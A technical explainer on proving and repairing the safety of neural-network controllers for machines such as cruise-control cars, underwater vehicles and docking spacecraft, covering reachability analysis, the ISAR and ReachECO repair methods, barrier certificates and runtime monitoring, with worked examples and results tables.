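Many engineers object that a probabilistic guarantee is too weak for a machine that can kill people. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists the main reasons: such guarantees can miss rare events, depend on assumptions about the inputs that may be false in practice, and break easily when conditions change.

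Some safety requirements are themselves probabilities. The reactor software had to work on 999 of 1,000 demands, a modest target that was acceptable because the plant had other defences, including a simpler backup system without software. If a backup also fails once in 1,000 demands and the two fail independently, both will fail on one demand in a million. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that how safe a critical system must be ultimately depends on the risk that society will accept. A test of 4,603 runs is the right kind of evidence for a target of one failure in 1,000 demands. Even so, the reactor's operator offered the test as an addition to the licensing process, which relied on qualitative arguments.

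The reply works only for targets within reach of testing, and Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as relatively modest. Demonstrating a target of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for a single machine. Simulation and rare-event sampling can shorten this greatly, but then the result also depends on the simulator and the tester's choice of sampling distribution. A backup that the tester can check separately may be a more realistic way to reach such a target, if it doesn't fail in the same situations as the neural controller. Joint failures are hard to test for because the system is designed to make them the rarest kind.

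## Proof by computing every reachable state

Testing can try only finitely many of the infinitely many possible initial states. Reachability analysis covers all of them at once by running the closed loop on sets of states instead of single states. The first set contains every initial state, and each later set contains every state the system could reach from the previous set in one control step. If the system cannot reach an unsafe state in any of these sets or while moving between them, every run from the initial set is safe.

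The true sets usually have awkward shapes, so a verifier replaces each one with a simpler shape that contains it. Kresse and colleagues use boxes, which have one interval per state variable. The extra states in a box can cause a false alarm but cannot cause the verifier to miss a collision.

### One control step at a time

Take the two cars again, with a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. One step of the analysis goes as follows:

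1. Enclose the current states in a box. Here the gap is between 50 and 52 metres, and the cars are closing at 9 to 10 m/s.
2. Bound the network's output over the whole box. Suppose it always brakes at between 1 and 2 m/s².
3. Put these ranges into the equations of motion. After the step, the gap is between 49.005 and 51.11 metres and the closing speed is between 8.8 and 9.9 m/s.
4. Cover the time between the two control actions. The gap shrinks throughout, so it stays between 49.005 and 52 metres.
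5. Check this range against the unsafe set. The gap never reaches zero, so the step is safe, and the next step starts from the new box.

Bounding the output is the hardest part for an ordinary neural network. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input $x$, two hidden neurons that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, x-1)$, and an output equal to the first minus the second. For every $x$ between 1 and 2, the output is 1. But the method treats the neurons' ranges, $[1, 2]$ and $[0, 1]$, as independent, even though the two neurons rise together, so it gives an output range of $[0, 2]$. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) note in *SafeAdapt* that these bounds get looser as networks get deeper and that tighter methods need more computation.

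The controllers of Kresse and colleagues avoid this problem because they assign one fixed action to each cell of the state space. The verifier cuts each box along the cell borders and looks up the action for each piece. It then merges pieces that land in the same cell into one larger box, which keeps the number of pieces manageable but adds more states that no run reaches.

A crash can begin and end between two control actions. Suppose the gap is 10 centimetres, the cars are closing at 5 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 100 m/s², the limit in the benchmark of Kresse and colleagues. Halfway to the next control step, the calculated gap is −2.5 centimetres. By the next step, the gap is 10 centimetres again and the cars are moving apart. An analysis of only the control steps would certify this crash as safe. Kresse and colleagues therefore cut each step into ten slices and enclose the motion in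 every slice. If a slice touches the unsafe set, they repeat the check with 100 slices before they accept the failure as real.

### A false alarm

In one example, a system has a single state variable $x$, its next state is $x - 0.5u$, and its controller is $u = x$. The starting states range from 1 to 2, and every state at or below 0.2 is unsafe. Each step halves the state, so after one step the true range is $[0.5, 1]$, which is safe.

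A verifier that treats $x$ and $u$ as two separate intervals gets a different answer. Both range from 1 to 2, so it computes

$$[1 - 0.5 \cdot 2,\;\; 2 - 0.5 \cdot 1] = [0,\; 1.5]$$

and reports a possible violation. The lower end combines a state of 1 with an action of 2, which never happens because the action always equals the state.

Splitting the starts at 1.5 removes the false alarm:

| Starts | Computed next states | True next states |
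|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1 |

The two smaller intervals have lower ends of 0.25 and 0.5, both above 0.2, so the system is safe for one step even though the computed ranges are still wider than the true ones.

The errors build up over time. In this system, every step halves the true width of an interval but multiplies the computed width by 1.5. A proof for two steps needs 21 equal pieces instead of two, unless the verifier splits again along the way. The verifier could also keep the relation between $x$ and $u$ as a formula, which here gives the exact answer, $0.5x$. A real network's output is rarely such a simple function of the state, so the formula usually needs an error margin, and these margins build up too.

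### Safe for a while and safe for good

Kresse and colleagues call a controller certified safe to horizon $H$ if the enclosures of all motion in the first $H$ steps, written $\overline{\text{Reach}}_H$, miss the unsafe set:

$$\overline{\text{Reach}}_H \cap U = \emptyset.$$

In the halving system, the controller's safety depends on the horizon. After two steps the true range is $[0.25, 0.5]$, which is safe. After three steps it is $[0.125, 0.25]$, and every start at or below 1.6 has led to a violation. The controller is therefore safe to horizon 2, but no verifier could prove it safe to horizon 3.

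A proof for all time doesn't require infinitely many steps. Let $\overline{X}_k$ be the union of all boxes at step $k$. If

$$\overline{X}_{k+1} \subseteq \overline{X}_k$$

and no motion up to that point has touched the unsafe set, the analysis has reached a fixed point. Whatever the system does from $\overline{X}_k$, it ends up back inside $\overline{X}_k$, so the steps that the verifier has already checked cover every later step as well.

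For example, if we replace the controller above with $u = x - 1.5$, which steers towards 1.5, and again split the starts at 1.5, the computed next states are $[1, 1.75]$ and $[1.25, 2]$. Their union is the original range, $[1, 2]$, so no run ever leaves it, and one step of analysis proves safety for all time. Without the split, the verifier would compute $[0.75, 2.25]$, which is larger than the starting range, and would find no fixed point at this step.

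For every cruise controller that Kresse and colleagues repaired, the computation of reachable states reached a fixed point within 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, so the proofs hold for a trip of any length. Docking runs end at the goal, which the last states reached after more than 850 steps.

### A correct network in an unsafe loop

Some proofs cover only a network's outputs. Suppose an engineer requires a cruise controller to brake at the full 5 m/s² whenever the gap is below 10 metres, and a verifier proves that the network does so for every input. The car can still crash, because at a closing speed of 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to avoid a collision. A controller that coasts until the gap falls below 10 metres would meet the requirement but hit the car in front.

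A verifier that checks only outputs can also report a fault for an input that never occurs in the closed loop. The network may give a very bad output for that input, but the controller may, for instance, always brake long before the car reaches that state.

Early work on reachability-based repair dealt with a single pass through the network or a single control step. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang (2021) adapted adversarial training, which retrains a network on inputs that make it fail, by finding those inputs with reachability analysis instead of the usual random attacks. One application was a set of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. A typical requirement might be that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead. Proving this doesn't show that two aircraft following the advice will stay apart, because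 that also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network advises next. Kresse and colleagues therefore class the method as one-step repair.

*SafeAdapt* offers a newer kind of proof about outputs, which covers a whole range of networks. An engineer first marks each pair of a state and an action as unsafe if the action could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. The method then lists all states with at least one unsafe action. Next, it looks for the largest interval around each weight of a trained network such that every network with weights in these intervals picks a safe action in every listed state. When the engineer retrains the network for a new task, the method moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end. The engineer therefore knows before retraining that the new network will still choose safe actions in the old task. Anisimov and colleagues tested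 this in two grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and has to avoid hazards such as holes in the ice.

In a grid world, this can prove that the closed loop always stays safe. If the list is complete, the labels are right and every listed state has a safe action, each step leads from one safe state to another. This argument fails for the braking car. With a gap of 39 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, no action causes a crash within the next 0.1 seconds, so the engineer marks none as unsafe. Just before the crash, every action is unsafe, so no network can meet the requirement there.

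The remedy is to mark an action as unsafe if it leads into the losing set, the states from which a crash is unavoidable. One-step checks are then enough if the losing set is known. Teuber and colleagues use a similar method for cruise control, checking the network's outputs against a region in which the car can always brake in time.

### Repair that keeps existing proofs

A repair can invalidate a safety proof even if the behaviour stays safe, because the proof was about the old network. Lu and colleagues designed the repair method ISAR to avoid this. It divides the set of initial states into small regions and uses the verifier Verisig to try to prove each one safe. It then protects the proved regions and tries to repair those in which at least one of 100 sampled initial states leads to a failure.

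The repair itself is a random search. The program adds a little noise to all the network's weights, simulates the sampled starts again and computes a score:

$$e = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in \hat{S}_{\text{repair}}} \rho(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{x \in \hat{S}_{\text{protect}}} \log \rho(x).$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the robustness score of the run from start $x$, $K$ is the number of samples per region, $L$ is the number of protected regions and $\lambda$ sets how much protection counts. The first part rewards progress in the region under repair. The logarithm in the second part makes losses matter more when margins are small, so a drop from 2 centimetres to 1 lowers the overall score as much as a drop from 2 metres to 1. The program uses simulated annealing, so it keeps changes that raise the overall score and occasionally one that lowers it, but it rejects any change that makes a protected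 sample fail. Once all the samples in a region succeed, that region becomes protected.

Running the verifier after every change would take far too long, so it runs only before and after the whole repair. During the search, the protection of regions already proved safe depends on samples, so one of these regions could fail the final check. Lu and colleagues report that this never happened.

They tried the method on two tasks. An underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and its initial set has 2,000 regions, each covering 10 centimetres of position and one degree of heading. The other task is the underpowered car in a valley, which has to reach the hilltop within 110 steps, so a failure there is a late arrival and not a crash. Its initial set has 900 regions. An earlier paper on the method, by Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), *Repairing Learning-Enabled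 Controllers While Preserving What Works*, gives the full counts:

| Controller | Proved | No proof, no failure found | Failing | Proofs lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Vehicle, unprotected search | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Vehicle, protected search | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Valley car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
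| Valley car, unprotected search | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |
| Valley car, protected search | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |

The protected search kept every proof in both tasks. Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions for the vehicle, but for the valley car it led to 66 fewer, and the unprotected search ended with more proved regions in total. Whether protection is worthwhile depends on how harmful a newly broken region would be. It is probably very valuable if people already rely on the controller from starting states in those regions.

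The repair rates of 81.4% for the vehicle and 23.5% for the valley car count a region as repaired if all 100 of its samples succeed after the repair, whether or not the verifier can prove the region. The vehicle has the higher rate, but a much smaller share of its repaired regions was proved. Its number of proved regions rose by 32, so the verifier proved at most 32 of the 730 repaired ones. For the valley car the number rose by 103, of which at most 11 came from the middle group, so the verifier proved at least 92 of the 123 repaired regions. The samples are also weaker evidence than a fresh test would be, because the algorithm draws them once, before the repair, and uses the same starts to guide the search and to count the successes.

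A region that loses its proof may or may not show failures in the samples. After the unprotected repair of the vehicle, 166 regions failed, exactly the 896 original failures minus the 730 repairs, so the nine regions that lost their proofs showed no failures in the samples. For the valley car, the same subtraction gives 334, but 363 regions failed. The other 29 were new failures, and the verifier had previously proved at least 18 of them.

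The counts for the protected repair of the valley car have a similar discrepancy. Subtracting 123 repairs from 523 failures leaves 400, not the reported 410. If the counts are right, ten of the eleven regions in the middle group acquired a failure. Lu and colleagues write that every sampled start that succeeded before the repair also succeeded after it, which suggests that one of the numbers is wrong. But the method does allow new failures, because it doesn't protect or repair regions where it has found neither a proof nor a failure.

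### What other repair methods lost

Lu and colleagues compared their search with several established methods. Two of these, STLGym and F-MDP, retrain the network by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the robustness score. F-MDP also gives the network hints designed by an engineer, such as whether the vehicle is close to danger. Each method ran with three learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and SAC.

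For the vehicle, A2C and PPO repaired between 69.5% and 81.3% of the failing regions but lost proofs far from the failures, while SAC hardly changed the controller. For the valley car, SAC repaired the most failing regions, 23.9% with STLGym and 27.3% with F-MDP, but its repair with STLGym lost 89.1% of the proved regions. A2C repaired about 11% of the failing regions and PPO 6.5%.

Two other methods trained the network to imitate a slower controller that plans ahead. For the vehicle, all the regions proved before repair could still be proved afterward, but these methods repaired fewer regions than ISAR. For the valley car, 89.1% and 91.3% of the proved regions could no longer be proved, and neither method repaired more than 6.7% of the failing ones. A planning shield, which overrides the network during operation, caused failures from 4.9% of the vehicle's successful starts and prevented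 them from 26.6% of its failing starts. For the valley car, it intervened wrongly from 41.8% of the successful starts and prevented failure from 3.1% of the failing ones.

These losses are large, but the setup of the comparison favours ISAR. The reinforcement learning methods trained only from failing starts, which makes regressions more likely. The imitation methods had very little to learn from in the valley, because the planner solved the task from only two of 8,173 failing starts. A retraining method that also received examples of the old controller's safe behaviour would have been a stronger baseline.

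Replacing the random search with gradient ascent, which always follows the steepest improvement, lost no proofs but repaired nothing, because gradient ascent found no improvement that left all the protected samples safe.

### Turning a failed proof into a repair

ISAR uses the verifier only to decide which regions to protect and to check the result. ReachECO, by Kresse and colleagues, uses the failed proof to work out the repair. Its name comes from engineering change orders, small late corrections to a finished circuit design.

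ReachECO computes the reachable boxes forwards, one step at a time, until a box fails a check. A box fails if the motion during the next step touches the unsafe set, or if the next box touches the known part of the losing set, which may initially be just the unsafe set. Before accepting a failure, the program recomputes the last step without merging boxes. If the failure disappears, merging caused it, and the program stops merging there.

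For a real failure, the program looks for another action in the failing box. If no action is safe, it goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for an action there, followed by a safe action in every box that could come next. With each step back, the plan gets one step longer:

$$\exists a_0 \;\; \forall B_1 \;\; \exists a_1 \;\; \forall B_2 \;\; \exists a_2 \;\dots$$

In words, there must be a first action such that, for every box $B_1$ it could lead to, there is a second action such that, for every box $B_2$ that could follow, and so on. This resembles a game in which the controller picks the actions and an opponent picks the worst box each action allows. The program stores every winning plan it finds.

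The plans from different failures may conflict. For example, as a car approaches an obstacle, one failing box may require steering left and another steering right. If both boxes lie in the same cell, the controller can't do both, because each cell has only one action. A constraint solver looks for a single choice of actions that satisfies one stored plan for each failure and stays close to the original controller. It spends up to 60 seconds looking for a closer match, then uses the best choice found. If no choice works, the program goes back another step for the conflicting failures, to a time when the two boxes may still have been in different cells. It returns "unknown" only if it can't resolve a failure even from the first step.

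After a successful repair, the program resumes the forward analysis from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

### How much it helps to know what is already lost

In the earlier two-car example, the third step of coasting made a crash unavoidable, but the crash came about 34 steps later. A program that treats only a gap of zero as unsafe detects the problem at the crash and has to work back through all those steps. Checking against the losing set instead lets it detect the problem at the third step, so it only has to replace that action.

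The program can also learn the losing set as it goes. If every available action leads from a box into states that it already knows to be lost, the box is lost too, and the program never has to search from there again. Kresse and colleagues measured the effect on five cruise controllers, with starting gaps of up to 30 metres:

| What the program knew or tried | Seconds for repair and proof |
|---|---|
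| Only the unsafe set, without learning lost states | 163 ± 103 |
| The unsafe set, learning lost states along the way | 29 ± 20 |
| Part of the losing set, computed in advance | 11 ± 5 |
| The unsafe set, with learning, trying only full braking | 5 ± 1 |
| The exact losing set | 3 ± 1 |

The first three rows used a menu of 11 actions. With gaps of up to 100 metres, some plans needed at least 11 steps, which allows $11^{11}$, or about 285 billion, action sequences. Searching the full menu was no longer feasible. The program still succeeded in 19 seconds when it tried only full braking, and in 2 seconds when it was given the exact losing set. Trying only full braking also requires the engineer to know in advance that braking is the best way to avoid a collision, and many machines have no single action that is always safest.

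Kresse and colleagues also combined verification with ordinary retraining. They gave the retraining loop the exact losing set and mixed 100,000 safe examples from the old controller into the training data. For the same type of controller, this took 25 seconds and ended with a proof, but it changed the action in 96.9% of states, compared with 8.2% for ReachECO. For a conventional network, it took about half an hour and changed 47.8%.

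Fu and Li's patch networks changed the action in only 1.2% of states, partly because the original network was safer to begin with. But there is no closed-loop proof for the patched network, because the verifier could not handle it. An engineer who wants a proof therefore needs a repair that leaves the controller in a form the verifier can process.

In the other two tasks, repair and proof together took 42 seconds for a car steering around obstacles and 15 to 65 minutes for docking a spacecraft. The docking program tried only actions from a slow backup controller that heads straight for the docking point.

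### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about ReachECO. By the soundness theorem, if the program returns a controller with horizon $H$, no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set in the first $H$ steps, or at any later step if the analysis reached a fixed point. This assumes that every enclosure contains all the motion it should, including the effects of computer rounding, and that the equations describe the real system.

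The termination theorem guarantees that the program always stops, either with a certified controller or with "unknown". The controller has finitely many cells, with finitely many permitted actions in each, so only finitely many repaired controllers are possible. Every failure adds a requirement that the current controller does not meet, so the program can't try the same controller twice. Retraining on counterexamples has no such guarantee. The theorem gives little practical assurance about running time, because the obstacle car has 40,000 cells with up to nine permitted actions each, and the number of possible controllers therefore has about 38,000 digits.

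The completeness theorem gives conditions under which the program will not answer "unknown". Suppose some controller with the same cells and actions would pass the program's own safety check at every step up to the horizon. If the program tries every action and the solver never runs out of time, the program is certain to find a certified controller, though perhaps a different one. Trying every action usually takes too much computation, so Kresse and colleagues add a version in which the search need not try them all, as long as it happens to include the actions of one controller that would pass.

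This completeness holds only relative to the enclosures. In the false alarm above, the halving controller was safe for one step but failed the check because the intervals were too wide. If every controller fails for the same reason, the program returns "unknown" even though safe controllers exist. "Unknown" may mean that the task is impossible from some starting state, that the boxes are too coarse, that the cells are too large, or that the search tried too few actions.

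### How far this scales

The biggest obstacle is the number of state variables. If a proof needs 21 pieces along each axis, as the two-step proof above did, a system with two variables needs 441 boxes and one with four needs about 194,000. A drone with twelve variables would need about 7 quadrillion. Real verifiers split only where they have to, but the number of boxes still grows rapidly with the number of variables. Kresse and colleagues tested three systems, each with two or four variables, and call scaling to more variables the most important remaining challenge.

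Long horizons also take a lot of computing time. Verisig took about six minutes per region for the underwater vehicle, with its 30 steps, and about 33 minutes per region for the valley car, with its 110. Checking all 2,000 vehicle regions once takes roughly 200 hours of processor time, and checking the 900 valley regions takes almost 500. The work is easy to run in parallel, and Lu and colleagues spread it over 40 processors in the earlier study. But these times are for tiny regions and small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each for the vehicle and 16 each for the car.

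The yearly ARCH-COMP competition compares verification tools and has a category for systems with neural controllers. Four tools took part in this category in 2026, on 12 benchmark problems. According to Kresse and colleagues, no tool in the 2025 competition could prove the competition's own docking controller safe for the full set of initial states, even over just 40 steps.

Kresse and colleagues proved that a spacecraft starting anywhere in a larger initial set stays safe until it docks, but they did so for their own controllers, which are designed to be easier to verify. Dividing the state space into cells removes the need to bound a neural network's output, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their docking controllers have about 689 million cells for four variables, and the same resolution with twelve would give more than $10^{26}$. Their enclosures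 of the motion are also specific to each task, so an engineer with a different machine would need new ones.

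## Proof by barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that can prove safety for all time through conditions that concern only a single step. The engineer therefore does not have to follow sets of states forward, which reachability analysis requires.

### The three conditions

For a system that moves in discrete steps, Lv and colleagues use a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and require

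$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every } x \in X_0,\\
B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every } x \in U,\\
B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) &\le \lambda B(x) && \text{for every } x \notin U.
\end{aligned}
$$

The proof of safety is by induction. Every run starts where $B$ is at most zero. Suppose $B$ is at most zero at some step. The current state can't be unsafe, because $B$ is positive at every unsafe state, so the third condition applies. The next value of $B$ is at most $\lambda$ times the current value, so it is also at most zero. $B$ is therefore at most zero at every step, and the run never enters $U$.

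As an example, take a system whose next state is $0.5x$. It starts between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if $|x| \ge 2$. Let $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. On the initial set $x^2$ is at most 1, so $B$ is at most 0. On the unsafe set $B$ is at least 3. For the third condition,

$$B(0.5x) - 0.25\,B(x) = (0.25x^2 - 1) - (0.25x^2 - 0.25) = -0.75,$$

which is negative for every $x$. No run ever leaves the interval $[-1, 1]$, where $B$ is at most zero. A reachability analysis would look for the same kind of set as its fixed point.

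The induction uses the third condition only at states where $B$ is at most zero. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a paper on certificates written by language models, requires it only there (with the signs reversed). Requiring it at all safe states can rule out useful certificates. In the earlier example, two cars 39 metres apart and closing at 20 m/s crash about 34 steps later however hard the rear car brakes. Every state before the crash is safe, so $B$ would have to shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ at each step and still be positive at the crash. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it would have to start about $3 \times 10^{20}$ times as high as it ends.

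The discrete conditions also miss crashes that begin and end between control steps. To rule these out, an engineer can enlarge the unsafe set by the distance the system can travel in one step, or use a continuous-time certificate like the one trained for the delivery drone.

### What a repair does to the proof

The controller appears only in the third condition, and that condition at a state depends only on the action at that state. After a local patch, if $B$ and the initial and unsafe sets stay the same, the engineer needs to recheck only the states where the action changed. Reachability analysis can't be limited to those states, because a patch can change which states the system visits later. After retraining, the engineer has to recheck every state.

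A repaired controller can be safe and still fail the check with the old certificate. Suppose the repaired controller in the example acts more gently, so that the next state is $0.9x$. The system is still safe, since every step brings it closer to zero. But at $x = 1.5$ the next value of $B$ is 0.82, and the third condition allows only 0.31. Changing $\lambda$ to 0.81 is enough to restore the certificate in this case. A neural certificate usually needs retraining, which is why Yu and colleagues repair the controller and the certificate together. Repairing only the certificate can work only if the controller is already safe, because no function meets all three conditions for a controller that reaches an unsafe state from some initial state.

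Samari and colleagues point out that safety remains an open question when a search finds no certificate. The search may have used too small a network or conditions that were too strict. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), four attempts to train a certificate for a system with random disturbances failed under one set of conditions, while the corresponding attempts under two other sets all succeeded. Samari and colleagues describe one way to relax the conditions, a $k$-inductive certificate, whose value may rise by limited amounts for up to $k-1$ steps as long as it has no net rise over any $k$ steps.

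### Sampled states and all states

Training a neural certificate usually means penalising violations at sampled states. Suppose a repair of the example system goes wrong on a tiny interval: whenever $x$ is between −0.0005 and 0.0005, the next state is 3. The third condition now fails on an interval of length 0.001, while the safe states form an interval of length 4. The probability that 1,000 uniform samples all miss the fault is

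$$\left(1 - \frac{0.001}{4}\right)^{1000} \approx 78\%.$$

Checking sampled states would probably miss the faulty interval, and even 10,000 samples would miss it about 8% of the time. Yet every run from the initial set reaches that interval within 11 steps and then jumps to 3, which is unsafe, so simulating a single run for 12 steps would find the fault.

Checking states spread over the whole state space may find a fault sooner than test runs do if the controller fails only in a region that runs seldom visit. Using both methods makes sense, but neither covers every state.

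### Closing the gaps with a grid

A grid can prove the third condition everywhere if the engineer knows how fast the condition can change between grid points. Write the condition as $g(x) \le 0$, where

$$g(x) = B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) - \lambda B(x).$$

A Lipschitz constant $L$ is a limit on how steep $g$ can be: for any two states, the values of $g$ differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the states. Suppose every state is within a distance $\eta$ of some grid point. If

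$$g(\hat{x}) \le -L\eta$$

at every grid point $\hat{x}$, then $g$ cannot climb above zero anywhere between them.

In the original example, $B(0.5x)$ and $0.25\,B(x)$ each change by at most 1 per unit of $x$ on the safe interval, so $L = 2$ is a valid limit for their difference. Since $g$ is −0.75 at every grid point, $\eta$ can be as large as 0.375. Six evenly spaced points then prove the condition for the whole interval. (The true rate of change is zero, because the two parts rise and fall together. Adding their separate limits loses this information, much as interval arithmetic does.)

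The same six points would prove nothing about the faulty controller, because its jump to 3 means it has no finite Lipschitz constant. An engineer who estimated $L$ from the slopes between sampled states would probably not notice, because samples that miss the fault also miss the steep slope at its edge. A proof needs an upper limit on $L$ that is calculated from the network and the equations or known for some other reason.

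The method also works in the black-box setting. The engineer starts the system at each grid point, runs it for one step and records where it ends up. Samari and colleagues note that this suits simulators better than real machines because it requires many separate starts.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as does the number of boxes in reachability analysis. With 100 points per axis, a system with six state variables needs a trillion points, and checking them all takes about 12 days at a million checks per second.

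Another complete check, described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), turns barrier conditions into a problem for a general neural network verifier. Others apply to networks built from $\max(0, x)$ neurons, which are piecewise linear, and check the linear pieces one by one. Such networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, which complicates continuous-time conditions. According to *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025), some methods avoid this problem by using stricter conditions, and therefore reject some valid certificates.

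These checks also become slow as networks grow. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) used the tool SEEV to test certificates for a satellite with six state variables. SEEV took 50 seconds to verify a certificate with two hidden layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds to verify one with four. It did not finish within two hours on a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons. With 16 layers of 16 neurons, it could stop after six seconds because it had found a violation, and a single counterexample is enough to reject a certificate.

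### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues start with a controller that already has a valid certificate and confine changes to a box around a new obstacle. The old certificate may be negative on the obstacle, and the old controller may steer into it.

By default the box, called the repair region, extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's size on each side, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 gets a region from 0 to 5. Outside the box, the old controller and the old certificate $B$ stay in place. Inside it, a new certificate $B_{\text{new}}$ has to be at most zero wherever runs enter the box, positive on the obstacle, and consistent with the third condition. The method looks for $B_{\text{new}}$ in up to three stages:

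1. Keep the controller and adjust only the last layer of an existing certificate network, after stretching and shifting its old region to match the new box. The conditions at the grid points are then linear in the unknown weights, so a linear program can solve them. It minimises the total violation and succeeds if that reaches zero.
2. If some violation remains, change the controller inside the box as well. The program adjusts the controller's weights to reduce the remaining violation, solves the linear program again, and repeats.
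3. If time runs out, train a new controller and a new certificate from scratch, but only for the box.

The two certificates also have to fit together where runs cross the border. Let $E^-$ and $E^+$ be the states just before and just after a run enters the box, and let $D^-$ and $D^+$ be the states just before and just after it leaves. For some positive scaling factor $\alpha$, Lv and colleagues require

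$$\alpha \max_{E^+} B_{\text{new}} \le \lambda \min_{E^-} B, \qquad \max_{D^+} B \le \alpha\lambda' \min_{D^-} B_{\text{new}},$$

where $\lambda'$ is the constant used inside the box. These inequalities extend the third condition across the border. They also combine worst cases that may never occur in the same run. Suppose $B$ ranges from −4 to −1 just before entry and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The scaled new certificate must then be at most −2 at every entry state, although a run that came from −1 needs only −0.5. A larger $\alpha$ makes the entry inequality easier to satisfy but the exit inequality harder.

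A weaker condition is enough for safety alone. If $B_{\text{new}}$ is at most zero wherever runs enter and $B$ is at most zero wherever they leave, the induction carries over from one certificate to the other. The method may therefore reject some safe repairs.

### How well local repair worked

Lv and colleagues tested four small systems: two from lecture notes on nonlinear control (B1 and B2), the underpowered car in a valley, and a pendulum. They added five obstacles to each system, one after another, and compared local repair with retraining the controller and certificate from scratch for the whole state space. The reported times include verification.

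| System | First obstacle, full retraining | First obstacle, local repair | Each later obstacle, local repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Valley car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Adjusting the last layer of the certificate was enough in 15 of them. Three cases required a change to the controller, and two required retraining inside the box. Full retraining succeeded in only three cases and exceeded its two-hour limit in the other 17.

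Lv and colleagues report that their method was 17.3 times faster on average where retraining succeeded. That figure averages three ratios: about 22 for B1, 26 for B2 and 3.5 for the valley car. Each ratio is for the system's first obstacle, where local repair took longest on two systems and nearly longest on the third, so the advantage is probably larger for later obstacles. However, the baseline started from scratch, and full retraining that started from the old networks might have done better.

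Much of the gain seems to come from working on a small region. Lv and colleagues also timed retraining from scratch inside the box for every obstacle, which took between 173 and 715 seconds. Reusing the old certificate saved more time, but retraining only inside the box was enough to make the problem solvable.

The size of the box affects which stages succeed. In tests with the third obstacle, reducing the margin around it to 60% of the default made every stage fail on all four systems, presumably because the controller had too little room to steer away. When the margin was increased to 140%, adjusting the last layer was not enough on any of the four systems, and the valley car and the pendulum needed retraining inside the box.

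After five obstacles, the average reward, which includes a penalty of 50 points per collision, was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Some loss is unavoidable if the system has to take detours. The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, and the pendulum's rewards are negative.

A shield that overrides the old controller near the obstacle makes repair unnecessary, but it uses computing time in every run. Over 200 runs with one obstacle, the shield used more total time than local repair on every system. If the shield's time per run is constant, local repair takes less total time after about 50 runs for B1 and 130 for the pendulum. For an obstacle that will be gone after ten runs, the shield takes less time.

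### What the local proof depends on

Lv and colleagues prove that the combined certificate guarantees safety if both parts and the border conditions are valid. They also prove that their grid conditions imply the conditions at every state in the box. The margin for the third condition is

$$\delta = W L_\phi L_T\big(L_f(1 + L_\pi) + \lambda'\big)\,\eta,$$

where $W$ limits the size of the last layer's weights and the other constants limit how fast the earlier layers ($L_\phi$), the map between regions ($L_T$), the system ($L_f$) and the controller ($L_\pi$) can change. The proof fails if any of these limits is too low. Limits that are too high are safe, but because they multiply each other, they can make the required margin so large that no certificate meets it.

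The border conditions depend on the states at which runs enter and leave the box. Lv and colleagues compute these states by reachability analysis, so the certificate still requires tracking sets of states. Because the definition includes crossings at any future time, the analysis has to reach a fixed point or use some other set known to contain every later state.

The proof also assumes that the original certificate, the equations and the obstacle's position are correct. Lv and colleagues leave out sensor noise and model errors, but suggest enlarging the obstacle or the margins if the size of these errors is known. The box must not contain any initial states or any part of the old unsafe set. If there are several obstacles, no run may step directly from one box into another, so obstacles close together must be treated as one large obstacle. The machine also needs a safe way to wait during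 a repair, since the pendulum's first repair took more than 15 minutes.

If the first stage fails, no last layer within the weight limit satisfies the grid conditions for that controller, but a certificate with different earlier layers might still exist. Failure in the second stage is even less conclusive, because adjusting the controller step by step may miss a solution.

### Checking only the states ahead

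A system visits very few of the states that a full proof must cover. Henzinger and colleagues therefore verify the certificate while the system runs, and only for states it could soon reach. If a grid over the whole space needs about $(L/c)^d$ points, where $c$ is the required precision and $d$ is the number of state variables, a grid along a single run needs only about $L/c$.

The system's run cannot be predicted exactly, so the monitor uses the system's equations and known limits on the control action to over-approximate the set of reachable states. It does not need access to the controller. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system continues. Otherwise, the monitor finds the border where $B = 0$ and checks the linear pieces of the certificate there. If a piece fails, a backup controller takes over.

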